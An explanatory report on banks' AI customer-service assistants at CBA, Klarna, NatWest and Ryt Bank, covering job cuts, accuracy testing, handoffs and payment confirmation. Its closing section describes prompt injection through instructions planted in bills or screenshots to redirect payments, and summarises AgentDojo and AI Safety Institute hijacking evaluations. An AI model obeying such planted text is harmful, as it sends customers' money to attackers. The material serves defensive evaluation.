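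The Canary and Kindlee report no results for customers without a disability or other disadvantage. This is the main weakness, and a larger sample would not fix it. If the chatbots also failed 80% of conversations with those customers, the problem would be that they serve customers in general badly. Wheelchair users had the highest failure rate, at 89%, which is odd for a typed conversation and suggests that many failures had little to do with whether the customer could use the chatbot. Neither account explains who scored the conversations or what made a failure severe. The index also includes readiness for EU law, which is hard to judge from a chat.

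Canino's individual examples are more convincing than the scores. One chatbot told an older customer to log in to online banking after she said she had no digital access. Customers with impaired vision faced an identity check that required seeing the screen. A bank could reproduce either case in an afternoon and see the problem without an index.

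## Commonwealth Bank and Klarna: replacing call-centre staff with AI

In the United States, most of the evidence against banks' chatbots came from customers. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA, or CommBank), Australia's largest bank, call-centre staff disputed what the bank said about its voice bot. The bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 of their jobs, and reversed the decision within a month. Journalists often mention CBA together with Klarna, a Swedish company that has a banking licence and is best known for "buy now, pay later" loans. Klarna claimed that its chatbot did the work of 700 people, then started hiring people for customer service again in 2025. Both companies launched or tested new AI assistants in 2026.

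### The 45 jobs

CBA's voice bot went live in June 2025 on the bank's customer enquiries line. It works out what a caller wants and passes them to a suitable specialist if needed, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries would free staff for harder ones. The bot could save work by answering callers itself or by sending them to the right team first time, but only answering them itself reduces the number who need a person.

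In late July the Finance Sector Union said that the bank was cutting 90 jobs, including 45 in phone banking because of the bot. In *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the union added that the cuts covered staff who answered online chats, and that the bank was advertising for more staff in India. CBA confirmed 45 job cuts but denied moving work offshore, according to Lahiri's (2025) Reuters report, *Australian lender CBA to cut 45 jobs in AI shift*.

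The bank argued that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That figure became public largely through the union, which Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* cites as its source. Union members said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about its call figures and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

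On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, the bank dropped the cuts. It apologised to the 45 staff and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test a chatbot's responses, decided not to return. "Inadvertently, I was training a chatbot that took my job," she said, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

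### What the bank admitted

The bank's public admission was fairly narrow. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bank said that its assessment of the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. It called this an error and said it should have been more thorough. In the statement, the bank neither mentioned call volumes nor said that the bot had failed.

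According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to members, the bank's management admitted that it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. This suggests that managers knew calls were rising but expected the rise to be brief. However, this is the union's paraphrase of what the bank said during a dispute. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* offers some support, citing an Australian Financial Review report that the bank conceded calls had risen.

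Calls probably rose, but the reason is unknown. The evidence doesn't establish ITPro's conclusion that the bot wasn't delivering the reduction the bank had predicted.

The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week also looks too small on its own to justify cutting 45 jobs. On a 38-hour week, 45 full-time staff work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of those calls. Even if half their time went on breaks, training and waiting for calls, that would leave about 26 minutes a call, a long time for the kind of simple query a new voice bot can handle. Some of the 45 may have worked part-time, and the bank may have expected other savings, such as fewer transfers between teams.

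### How to tell whether a bot reduces calls

The bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. Suppose a bank's staff answer 100,000 calls a week, and a new voice bot then fully deals with 2,000 of them. If the bank raises a fee in the same month and customers make 5,000 more calls a week, staff will answer 103,000 and be busier than before, although without the bot they would answer 105,000. Managers could truthfully say that the bot had removed 2,000 calls a week, but they would still need all their staff, at least until customers stopped ringing about the fee.

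The extra calls could also come from the bot's own mistakes. Suppose it ends 2,000 calls a week without passing the caller to a person, and the bank counts them all as saved, which is the same flaw as in the containment rate. If 1,500 of those callers ring back and reach a person, the bot has saved only 500 calls. If it also sends 600 other callers to the wrong team, and each needs a second conversation, staff have 100 more conversations a week than they would without the bot.

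In both examples staff are busier after the launch, so the weekly total is no guide to whether the bot is helping. Comparing calls before and after the launch would have been especially weak evidence at CBA. The bank's contact centre was handling about 50,000 phone calls a day, according to Microsoft, which helped build its newer customer-service system. A drop of 2,000 a week is less than 1% of the weekly volume, and a public holiday or an app failure could easily change the total by more. The launch date was also a problem, because Australia's tax year ends on 30 June and customers may have had more reasons than usual to ring in July, though that is only a guess at why calls rose.

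A better test would assign customers at random. For eight weeks, say, the bank could send half its customers to the bot whenever they rang and the other half to the old menu, then count each group's conversations with staff. If each group had 500,000 customers, and those on the old menu had 400,000 conversations while those with the bot had 392,000, the bot would have cut conversations by 2%. A fee increase or a busy tax season would affect both groups about equally, so it would not distort the difference.

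Each customer has to stay in the same half throughout. If the bank assigned each call separately, someone whose problem the bot didn't solve on Monday might call back on Thursday and get the old menu, and the repeat call would count against the menu.

The bank would also need to count staff time. A bot tends to take the easiest calls, and 2,000 two-minute balance enquiries a week amount to only 67 hours of work, less than two full-time jobs. The remaining calls are longer on average, so staff can have nearly as much work even with fewer calls. The number of calls also falls when customers give up, so the bank should check whether people in the bot's half were more likely to complain, visit a branch or leave their problem unsolved.

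A bank that is unwilling to run two systems at once could introduce the bot on one phone line at a time and use the other lines for comparison, or record a forecast of calls before the launch and compare it with what happens. A forecast is the weakest option because it can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the bot. According to the union, CBA had misjudged how long the rise in calls would last.

### Klarna's 853 agents

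Klarna launched its customer-service assistant, which uses OpenAI's technology, in early 2024. In its first month the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, about two thirds of all Klarna's customer-service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of about 700 human agents. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Klarna had raised the estimate to 853, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant had saved $60 million.

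The figure of 853 agents is an estimate of how many more people Klarna would need without the assistant, not a count of job losses. It could include people Klarna would have hired as it grew. The estimate also depends on how many of the conversations a human would have handled. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 agents gives each of them nearly 3,300 a month, or more than 150 every working day. Agents can handle several chats at once, but this is still a lot unless many of the conversations were very short.

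Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, gives different numbers: about 1.3 million enquiries a month and the work of some 800 agents, which is half as many enquiries per agent. The two sources may be counting different things, and a figure in "agents" is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

In 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna would hire more people for customer service while keeping its AI strategy. Customers would be able to use basic AI support or choose a premium service with human staff. Klarna also tested a more flexible arrangement, recruiting some of its own customers to log in and answer questions when demand was high. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that Klarna rehired some of the staff it had replaced with chatbots. However, the new jobs sound rather different from the old ones,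 so the people hired may not be the same people who were replaced.

Kate Leggett, an industry analyst, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers from Klarna's assistant and that it could not handle more complicated questions. Klarna said that customer satisfaction had not fallen after the launch, and later that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

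These accounts are compatible if the assistant gets the easier questions. Someone who wants to know when a payment is due will probably be happy with a correct answer from anyone, while someone disputing a charge may be unhappy even with excellent help. If staff take most of the disputes, the assistant could match their satisfaction scores and still do worse than a person on the same question. Klarna could check this by sending a random sample of each kind of question to staff and comparing the scores, including those from customers who started with the assistant and were transferred to a person.

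### Both companies in 2026

CBA has expanded its use of AI since the reversal. By July 2026 its new system, built with Microsoft, was handling more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month, as Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, reports. A central agent works out what the customer wants and decides where to send them:

- Simple questions go to a chatbot.
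- For questions about the bank's public information, the system uses retrieval.
- Fraud disputes and other regulated matters follow a fixed series of steps.
- Customers whose language suggests that they are vulnerable go to a member of staff, who gets the details of the conversation so far.

This design is more cautious than letting one LLM handle everything, but it still depends on the central agent recognising a dispute or a vulnerable customer. If the agent misroutes a message, the protections on the correct route might not be applied. The bank moved nearly 700 topics from its old chatbot into the new software, about as many as Erica has, which slightly supports Bank of America's view that some 700 topics cover most of consumer banking.

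According to Microsoft, about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. A CBA manager called the improvement in digital and messaging channels a "step-change", but neither Microsoft nor Tarre gives an earlier figure for comparison or explains how the bank decides that an enquiry has been resolved. The figure also excludes phone calls, which were the subject of the bank's dispute with the union. CBA still uses AI on the phone, and says it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and lets them choose another channel.

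In May 2026 CBA also began testing CommBank Companion, an assistant in its app that answers questions about customers' own spending. CommBank (2026) says Companion can estimate whether someone could afford the repayments on a particular house but does not give financial advice or make decisions for customers. The first testers were employees and business customers. East & Partners' *CBA Launches Companion Agentic Assistant for Businesses* (2026) puts the number of business customers at about 10,000. Most of what Companion does needs only level 2 authority, though it can also change budgets and savings goals in the app.

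CommBank's *Reimagining banking* says in its small print that Companion isn't designed to receive notices about scams, disputed transactions or stolen phones, and that the bank may never review the chats. A customer who types "I didn't make this $60 payment" should not assume that the bank knows about it. The bank states the rule clearly, but someone who has just lost money is unlikely to look for it. Companion's reply needs to tell them to ring the bank or use another channel that can take the report.

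Klarna moved from answering questions to shopping on 17 November 2026, when it announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage that can book restaurants, handle returns, and find and buy products. Only a small group of early users had access at first, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026), and Klarna opened a waiting list for everyone else.

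Buying something requires at least level 3 authority, so customers can now lose money as well as time if the assistant makes a mistake. Klarna promises in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) that customers don't pay until the product arrives, which gives them a chance to notice a wrong order before paying. They would still have to send it back, possibly with the same assistant's help. Klarna has 122 million active customers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). If 1% of them made one purchase a month through the assistant and one order in 200 was wrong, there would be about 6,100 wrong orders a month.

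## NatWest in the United Kingdom: an AI agent that sorts fraud, scam and dispute reports

Commonwealth Bank's new system relies on a central agent to recognise fraud disputes. Researchers at NatWest, which has 19 million retail customers, have built an agent for that task alone. It questions a customer who reports a problem with a payment, decides what kind of problem it is and passes the case to a specialist team. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who all work for NatWest, report in *Helping Customers in Distress* that the agent classifies cases more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. They tested it with simulated customers and the bank's experts, and NatWest does not appear to have put it into general use.

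### Why the classification matters

Suppose £600 has left a customer's account. If a thief got into the account and sent the money, the case is fraud. If the customer sent it to someone pretending to be a builder, it is a scam. If the customer paid a genuine builder who never turned up, it is a dispute. Any of these customers might say "I've been defrauded" and choose "for fraud, press 1", so a phone menu can't separate the three kinds of case.

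The classification affects the customer's chances of getting the money back. In a case about a NatWest customer who had made the payments himself, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on complaints against financial companies, said the legal starting point is that a bank is expected to carry out payments its customer authorises. That puts someone who sent the £600 in a weaker position than someone whose account a thief used. But since October 2024 UK banks have been under a reimbursement requirement for authorised push payment scams, which NatWest Group defines as tricking someone into transferring money to a fraudster's account. The requirement doesn't help a customer whose genuine builder never turned up. Losses to authorised push payment scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

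A wrong classification also delays the bank's response. If a thief can still get into the account, they may steal more money while the report waits with the disputes team.

### How the agent sorts a case

The agent runs on a general-purpose LLM that NatWest has not trained further. The bank sets out its policies in written instructions to the model, which cover the agent's role, how to treat customers, the order in which to investigate and what it must not do. Staff can therefore change a policy by editing these instructions, or switch to another company's model without starting again.

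For the £600 payment, the agent might ask whether the customer made the payment, how they found the builder and whether they have heard from him since. It then summarises the facts and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. The agent can choose "inconclusive" instead of guessing, but Atreya and colleagues do not report how often it did so or who deals with those cases.

A second LLM monitors the conversation for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, then directs them to another route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Spotting vulnerability can also matter outside the chat. In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, NatWest said nobody had told it that a customer, Mrs J, was vulnerable, so it could not take this into account when deciding whether to process her payments.

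The agent talks with the customer and classifies the case, and neither task requires it to move money. If it makes a mistake, the specialist who receives the case has a chance to notice, but the customer will have lost time.

### Simulated customers built from old phone calls

NatWest had no labelled chat logs to test the agent on, so the researchers built simulated customers, which they call "digital twins", from transcripts of past phone calls. The test worked as follows:

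1. The researchers matched each transcript with the bank's record of the case, which shows how the bank classified it.
2. Software combined the transcript, the customer's characteristics and the transaction details into instructions for an LLM, which played the customer.
3. The simulated customer chatted with the agent, and the agent classified the case.
4. The researchers compared the agent's answer with the bank's record.

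The test covered about 3,000 cases. Its main advantage is that the bank can repeat the whole test whenever it edits the agent's instructions or changes the model, without exposing real customers to the agent's mistakes.

But a transcript records a call in which an employee has already drawn out the facts, so a simulated customer has the full story ready. A real customer may leave out the embarrassing part, such as having read a passcode to a stranger. The transcript could even reveal the correct category. If the employee had said "I'll put you through to the scams team", the simulated customer might repeat it. Atreya and colleagues do not say whether they removed such remarks. They write that the simulated customers' messages mirrored real conversations, but give no figures.

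*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle complaints, does report ratings for its own simulated customers. People with at least two years' experience in service jobs rated 200 conversations and gave the customers an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism. For staying in character, 99.0% of ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 88.5% for responding to what the agent had just written.

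Those results are encouraging for the method, although they come from a different simulator. Simulated customers can also be believable without being typical. NatWest needs them to forget, confuse and conceal things about as often as real customers do, and nobody can judge that by reading the conversations one at a time.

### How large the accuracy gain is

Atreya and colleagues ran the simulated cases with five models and compared each with the old phone menu.

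| Model | Accuracy gain over the menu | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 20.0% | 16.0 to 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.3% | 17.5 to 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.7% | 26.5 to 33.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.4% | 24.8 to 31.4 |
| GPT-5 (preliminary) | 30.6% | 27.1 to 33.9 |

The intervals for the best three models overlap too much for the test to rank them reliably. They also reflect only the chance involved in which cases were included, not the possibility that real customers behave differently from simulated ones, which is probably the larger uncertainty.

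The size of the improvement is hard to judge because NatWest has not published the menu's accuracy, and it is unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If the menu classified 60% of cases correctly, a relative gain of 30.6% would bring the agent to 78%, while a gain of 30.6 percentage points would bring it to 91%.

Since the agent can't be right more than 100% of the time, the menu was right in at most 77% of cases if the gain is relative, or 69% if it is in percentage points. So the agent beat a system that got at least 23% of cases wrong and could not ask follow-up questions. A comparison with a trained employee asking the same questions would be a harder test, and more useful to a bank deciding whether the agent should take over this part of the employee's work.

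NatWest's fraud and disputes experts also tested the agent by chatting with it through a web page in three rounds. The gain was 16.0%, about half the best simulated result. Early versions of the agent may explain part of the difference, because the researchers used the experts' feedback to improve it. Real people may also be harder to classify than simulated customers. The 16.0% is probably the better guide to live use, although experts who are calmly playing victims and know how the bank distinguishes a scam from a dispute are still easier to classify than most customers.

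An agent can also have high overall accuracy but do poorly on one kind of case. Suppose 1,000 reports consist of 600 frauds, 300 disputes and 100 scams. An agent that classified 95% of the frauds and disputes correctly, but only half of the scams, would still have an overall accuracy of 90.5%. Atreya and colleagues do not break their results down by type of case.

### If 1,000 customers need a person

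The model that decides when to hand customers over had precision and recall above 90% in all the main situations tested. Precision is the share of handoffs that were needed, and recall is the share of customers needing a handoff who got one.

With 90% recall, 900 of every 1,000 customers who need a person would reach one and 100 would stay with the software. Some of those 100 might be transferred later in the chat or ask for a person, but vulnerable customers who have just lost their savings may be less likely to ask.

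The real number could be higher, because the researchers measured handoffs with a set of trigger phrases. "I have dementia" is easy to recognise, but "My husband always did the banking" might mean that the customer is recently widowed and has never used the app, or only that her husband is at work.

Precision would probably fall in live use, even if the model's error rates stayed the same. Suppose the test had 1,000 messages that needed a handoff and 1,000 that did not. With precision and recall both at 90%, the model would correctly hand over 900 of the first group and wrongly hand over 100 of the second. If 10,000 real customers used the agent and 1,000 of them needed a person, the same error rates would produce 900 necessary handoffs and 900 unnecessary ones. The bank should accept the unnecessary handoffs, because each takes a few minutes of staff time, whereas a missed handoff could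 leave someone in distress without help.

### Guardrails and English-only chats

The input guardrails detected prompt injection and hate speech with more than 98% accuracy, and the output guardrails detected hallucinations with more than 95% accuracy. At 95%, the output guardrails would still misjudge 50 of every 1,000 replies, either letting a false statement reach the customer or blocking a correct reply. The researchers also checked that the guardrails let through relevant accusations and harmless mentions of protected characteristics, such as religion or disability. Some fraud victims need to make such accusations, for example to report that a relative took their card.

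NatWest staff also tried to manipulate the agent, and the researchers fixed the weaknesses this exposed. The fixes worked against the original attacks when these were replayed, but new attacks could still succeed, and outsiders might well think of some that the staff did not.

The guardrails also block messages that aren't in English, so the accuracy figures leave out customers who can't describe a fraud in English. The bank has made this limit explicit, but Atreya and colleagues don't explain what happens after the agent rejects a message. Connecting the customer to an interpreter would be far better than asking them to write in English.

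### Using one model to grade another

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade them as well. It gave yes-or-no ratings, with reasons, on qualities such as compliance, factual accuracy and empathy. Its ratings matched people's 79–92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the quality of the closing summary, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The researchers calculated the accuracy gains from the bank's case records, not from these ratings.

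Agreement of 60% is worse than it sounds, because a person and a model that each answered "yes" to 80% of conversations at random would agree 68% of the time (both saying yes in 64% of cases and no in 4%). If each said yes to 90%, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Atreya and colleagues report that experts' ratings on key measures exceeded 75–80%, so even the lower end of the 79–92% range may be only a little better than chance.

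People might also disagree about empathy, in which case no model could match them all. The complaints study checked for such disagreement by having three people score the same 200 conversations for fairness, including the agent's treatment of the customer. Their scores were strongly correlated, at 0.77 to 0.83 on average, so people can agree on somewhat subjective qualities if they have a detailed scoring guide. NatWest could run the same check on empathy before concluding that the model is the problem.

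An AI grader can also miss a serious failure in a conversation that reads well. For this reason, *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against simulated fraudsters, includes fixed checks on the agent's actions. For NatWest's agent, a fixed check could confirm that every customer who asked for a person got a phone number. Atreya and colleagues themselves suggest that people may need to review emotionally difficult cases in live use.

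### What Cora offers customers in late 2026

NatWest launched Cora, its everyday assistant, in 2017. Cora answers questions at any hour and passes customers to staff if it can't help, according to NatWest's *Support centre*. Customers who log in can do more. At NatWest International, a sister brand, they can, for example, change an address, order a PIN reminder, report a lost debit card or ask about a transaction. Changing an address needs at least level 3 authority, while looking up a transaction needs only level 2.

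By the end of 2025, 21 of Cora's "customer journeys", the bank's term for tasks such as asking about a mortgage, used generative AI, up from four. The rest still used older technology, and NatWest Group's *Investor Spotlight* (2025) describes plans to move them over. Before the upgrade, Cora responded to mortgage questions with a link to a general page, but it can now answer them itself.

NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI* reports that retail customers had 12.9 million conversations with Cora in 2025. That is about 1.1 million a month, compared with roughly 3 million non-digital contacts. Over four years, calls to the bank's call centres fell by about a third while use of Cora rose by around 60%. As at Commonwealth Bank, the timing alone does not show that the assistant caused the fall, especially as NatWest was also adding features to its app at the time.

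The bank is also testing Spending Chat, which answers questions about a customer's spending. In February 2026, NatWest Group planned to give 25,000 customers, about 0.2% of its app users, access by the end of March. In late November, it was still testing the tool with selected customers. Spending Chat accepts speech as well as text, and NatWest is working with the chip company Nvidia to help it understand regional accents better (Faridi, 2026, *NatWest And Nvidia Enhance AI Spending Tools To Improve UX*).

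It is less clear whether the fraud agent is in use. Atreya and colleagues call it "deployed" in their list of contributions, but they report no results from live customers and conclude that it is suitable for deployment. In February the bank wrote that agentic AI in Cora "will enable" customers to report and resolve fraud. In July NatWest Group named the spending trial as its example of agentic AI for customers, and its November summary of what Cora offers does not mention a fraud agent. A small pilot is possible, but general use seems unlikely. NatWest says business customers can already report fraud through Cora, but that doesn't mean the new agent handles those reports.

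NatWest is testing a different agent with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Paul Dongha, the bank's head of responsible AI, said in May 2026 that the agent investigates complaints and summarises them for an employee to approve. It was not yet live either.

If NatWest launches the fraud agent, it will also have to persuade customers to type their reports instead of phoning. Most preferred to report suspected fraud by phone in March 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and the bank hoped that generative AI would change this.

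## Ryt Bank in Malaysia: an LLM that prepares payments

Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank, has an LLM assistant called Ryt AI that helps customers make payments, whereas NatWest's fraud agent cannot move money and deals with payments that have already gone wrong. A customer can type "Transfer RM10 to Mike" (RM is the Malaysian ringgit), and Ryt AI fills in the details and waits for approval. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL Group launched the bank in August 2025 in partnership with Sea Limited, a Singapore technology company. Ryt Bank (2025) advertised itself as the world's first AI-powered bank.

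### From a message to a payment

Chua and colleagues report that sending money in an ordinary banking app takes five to eight screens and 30–45 seconds. Ryt AI replaces those screens with one conversation, which passes through six steps.

| Step | What carries it out | What happens to "Transfer RM10 to Mike" |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | LLM | Labels the message safe |
| Intent classifier | LLM | Picks "payment" from six kinds of request |
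| Payment agent | LLM | Fills in "Mike" and "10.00" and asks for anything missing |
| Validation | Fixed code | Checks that the amount is above zero and the bank's name is valid |
| Payment system | Fixed code | Checks the balance, transfer limits and money-laundering rules |
| Confirmation | The customer | Approves, declines or edits the payment |

The guardrail's forbidden categories include fraud and requests for private data. When staff learn of a new attack, they can block its wording within hours by editing the model's instructions, and later train the model to recognise it.

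The intent classifier has far fewer options than Erica's 700, because it only decides which part of the system takes over. Besides payments, it recognises questions about past transactions, account details, spending patterns and the bank's products, as well as small talk. The bank trained it on about 100,000 anonymised examples full of typos, slang and mixed languages, such as "tsfr 200 to bank acc".

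The payment agent fills five fields: the recipient's name, their bank, an account number (or a phone or ID number), the amount and a reference. "Transfer RM10 to Mike" supplies only the name and the amount, and the reference defaults to "Funds Transfer". If Mike is a saved or recent recipient, the agent can presumably reuse his account details. Otherwise, it asks for them. In the version that Chua and colleagues describe, a customer who asks for two transfers has to choose which to make first.

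All three LLM steps use the same model, ILMU, with a small add-on trained for each step. The bank's version of ILMU is small for an LLM, with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its developers trained it mainly for Malay, English and Chinese.

The fixed code can stop an impossible payment, but it can't detect a valid payment that the customer didn't intend. If the model writes RM100 instead of RM10, the amount is still above zero and the customer can probably afford it. If the customer knows two people called Mike and the model picks the wrong one, the account is still valid. Only the customer can catch these mistakes, so the confirmation step is the main safeguard against them.

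Some payments require two-factor authentication, such as a fingerprint or password in addition to the approval. Transfers between people require it when a single payment or the day's total exceeds RM250 (about $60). For payments to businesses, only the size of each payment counts. A customer who sends Mike RM130 twice in a day must authenticate the second transfer, but can make three RM240 payments to a shop with one tap each.

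Two-factor authentication protects against a thief who has picked up the customer's phone. It does little to prevent a payment to the wrong Mike, because a fingerprint proves who is approving the payment, not that the details are right.

### What the bank's researchers measured

Chua and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 conversations that an LLM drafted and experts corrected. Some included up to ten earlier exchanges. In at least one published example, the customer gives the recipient's name, bank, account number and amount in a single sentence, which is much tidier than the messages the bank trained on. A system could do well on requests like that and still struggle with vague ones like "pay people I owe".

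The researchers compared ILMU with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on accuracy, speed, cost, safety and language. They report only scores adjusted for comparison on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model might score near 1 on accuracy because it got almost everything right, or just because it beat the other four. The four models compared with ILMU are also several generations old by late 2026, and ILMU had the advantage of training on Malaysian banking messages.

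The figures from live use are more informative. At the time of the paper, Ryt AI had more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. Hallucinations occurred in fewer than 1.5% of logged cases, mostly in answers to general questions where the model had too little information. The bank's own limits on the hallucination rate are 0.5% for payments and other high-stakes tasks and 2% for other tasks.

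PYMNTS's *Chat-First Finance* reports that ILMU hallucinated in less than 0.5% of high-risk tasks, which is an upper limit rather than a measured rate. Chua and colleagues say only that such cases are rare. They do not say how many logged conversations they checked or who decided what counted as a hallucination.

It is also unclear how the logs fit with the bank's privacy design. According to the same paper, the system discards the customer's messages, the extracted fields and the decisions when a session ends, yet also provides an audit trail. Ryt Bank's *Ryt AI Terms and Conditions* (2025) also allow the bank to use customers' messages and the assistant's replies to improve the service. The bank may keep some records separately. If it doesn't, a customer who typed RM10 but had RM100 sent will have trouble proving it.

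Five of the nine researchers list Ryt Bank or its sister company YTL AI Labs, which develops ILMU, as an affiliation. The other four are at Universiti Malaya. The company ties gave the team access to live data but also an interest in good results, so it would help if someone outside the YTL group repeated the test.

They describe Ryt AI as the world's first regulator-approved system in which conversational AI is a bank's main interface, but they do not support this with a systematic survey of other banks. They also write that Erica does not initiate payments, but both Erica and U.S. Bank's rule-based assistant could already prepare or start them. The narrower claim that Ryt Bank was the first to use an LLM to prepare or start payments may well be true.

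The description of Ryt AI as the "main interface" is also doubtful, because it is optional under the bank's terms and customers can bank through the app's ordinary screens. The paper cites the bank's licence to support "regulator-approved", but the licence doesn't show that the central bank tested how reliably the assistant fills in a payment.

### What the confirmation step has to catch

Suppose the payment agent makes a mistake in 0.5% of payments. At 80,000 transactions a month, customers would see 400 wrong payments on their confirmation screens. If they noticed 95% of them, 20 would still go out. To let only one through a month, customers would have to catch 399 out of 400.

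The true number could be much lower, since 0.5% is the most the bank says it will tolerate. It could also be higher, because the limit covers only hallucinations. If a customer has saved two people called Mike and the agent picks the wrong one, that is a serious mistake, but it might not count as a hallucination because both names are on the customer's list.

Customers would get very little practice at spotting these errors. The 50,000 users made 80,000 transactions, an average of 1.6 each a month. At an error rate of 0.5%, the average user would see a wrong payment about once every ten years. Someone who has approved a hundred payments without a problem has little reason to check the next one closely.

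Paying by conversation is also faster partly because customers spend less time looking at the details, which gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake. In the older design, customers type the account number and amount, so they have already looked at both before the summary appears. With Ryt AI, the confirmation screen may be the first place they see the account number.

Experiments on other payment systems suggest that people often miss changes to payment details. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues, 2008), volunteers used a simulated online bank that texted them the details of each payment to check. When the account number in the message differed from the one they had entered, some volunteers approved the payment anyway, and small differences were harder to spot than large ones.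 Long numbers are no easier to compare in a 2026 phone app, although the setting is different.

A name is much easier to check. Ryt Bank uses DuitNow, Malaysia's instant transfer service, which lets people send money to a phone number or national ID number. Under Ryt Bank's *DuitNow Transfer Terms and Conditions* (2025), the bank looks up the number in a national database and displays the recipient's registered name before the customer confirms. This check is valuable because the name comes from the database, not the LLM. A customer who wants to pay Mike Tan but reads "Siti Aminah" on the screen can easily see the mistake.

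How the bank produces the rest of the screen also matters, because a summary written by an LLM could show "RM10 to Mike" while the payment had a different amount or recipient. Chua and colleagues describe a structured preview based on the extracted fields, so the customer probably sees the same values the payment system will use.

Ryt Bank could test the confirmation step by inviting volunteers to make payments with test money, changing the recipient or the amount in a few of them, and counting how many people tap Approve on the altered payments. It could then try alternatives, such as highlighting recipients the customer has never paid or asking customers to repeat unusually large amounts. The bank could also report how often customers choose Edit or Decline, although some will have changed their minds. Chua and colleagues report neither this rate nor how often people approve altered payments.

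Even a customer who reads every word may approve a fraudulent payment. Tookitaki, a company that sells fraud-detection software, reports that according to Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, about 95% of online fraud cases in the country involve transfers that victims made themselves after someone deceived them. A customer who believes a fake landlord, for example, will see the name and deposit they expect on the screen, so the bank needs other protection for these cases. Tookitaki also reports that the central bank's revised technology rules require banks to analyse transactions in real time and to be able to block suspicious ones.

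### Getting the money back

Customers can't cancel a DuitNow transfer once it has gone through. If they paid the wrong person, they can ask Ryt Bank to recover the money, but how easy that is depends on how soon they ask.

- **Within ten business days:** Ryt Bank works with the recipient's bank to return the money within seven business days, if the recipient still has enough in the account.
- **From 11 business days to seven months:** the recipient's bank must first notify the recipient, who can produce evidence that the money is theirs.
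- **After seven months:** the recipient has to agree.

The ten-day period suits someone who notices a mistake straight away. A customer who sent a saved recipient RM100 instead of RM10 might not find out until they check their balance, and by then the recipient may have spent the money.

Customers have more protection for payments they did not authorise. The bank has 14 calendar days to investigate, and it reverses the payment if it finds that the customer did not cause it. But a customer who tapped Approve on a payment that Ryt AI had filled in wrongly would probably struggle to call it unauthorised. The terms make customers responsible for checking the recipient's name, and the separate terms for Ryt AI say that the bank does not review the assistant's output and that customers must judge its accuracy.

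### Bills and screenshots that contain instructions

Customers can also photograph a bill or attach a WhatsApp screenshot, and Ryt AI will prepare the payment, according to SoyaCincau, a Malaysian technology site. Software reads the text in the image, and the payment agent looks for the account number and amount.

This makes prompt injection a practical concern. Even if the customer's own message is harmless, somebody else wrote the bill, and text planted in it might lead the assistant to prepare a payment to a different account from the one the customer expects. A criminal can also print a false account number on a fake bill, but that is ordinary invoice fraud and works just as well on a customer who types in the number by hand. With prompt injection, the bill could look right to the customer and the assistant could still prepare the wrong payment.

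Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to measure how often such attacks succeed. It gives agents 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings, one of them a bank, and hides malicious instructions in the files and messages the agents read. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and in some versions the attacker tries to get money sent to their own account. The bank setting accounts for 144 of the benchmark's 629 attack cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.

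Across all four settings, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a second model to detect attacks cut that to 8%. These rates depend on which attacks the researchers used. In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that it had written new attacks for AgentDojo. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

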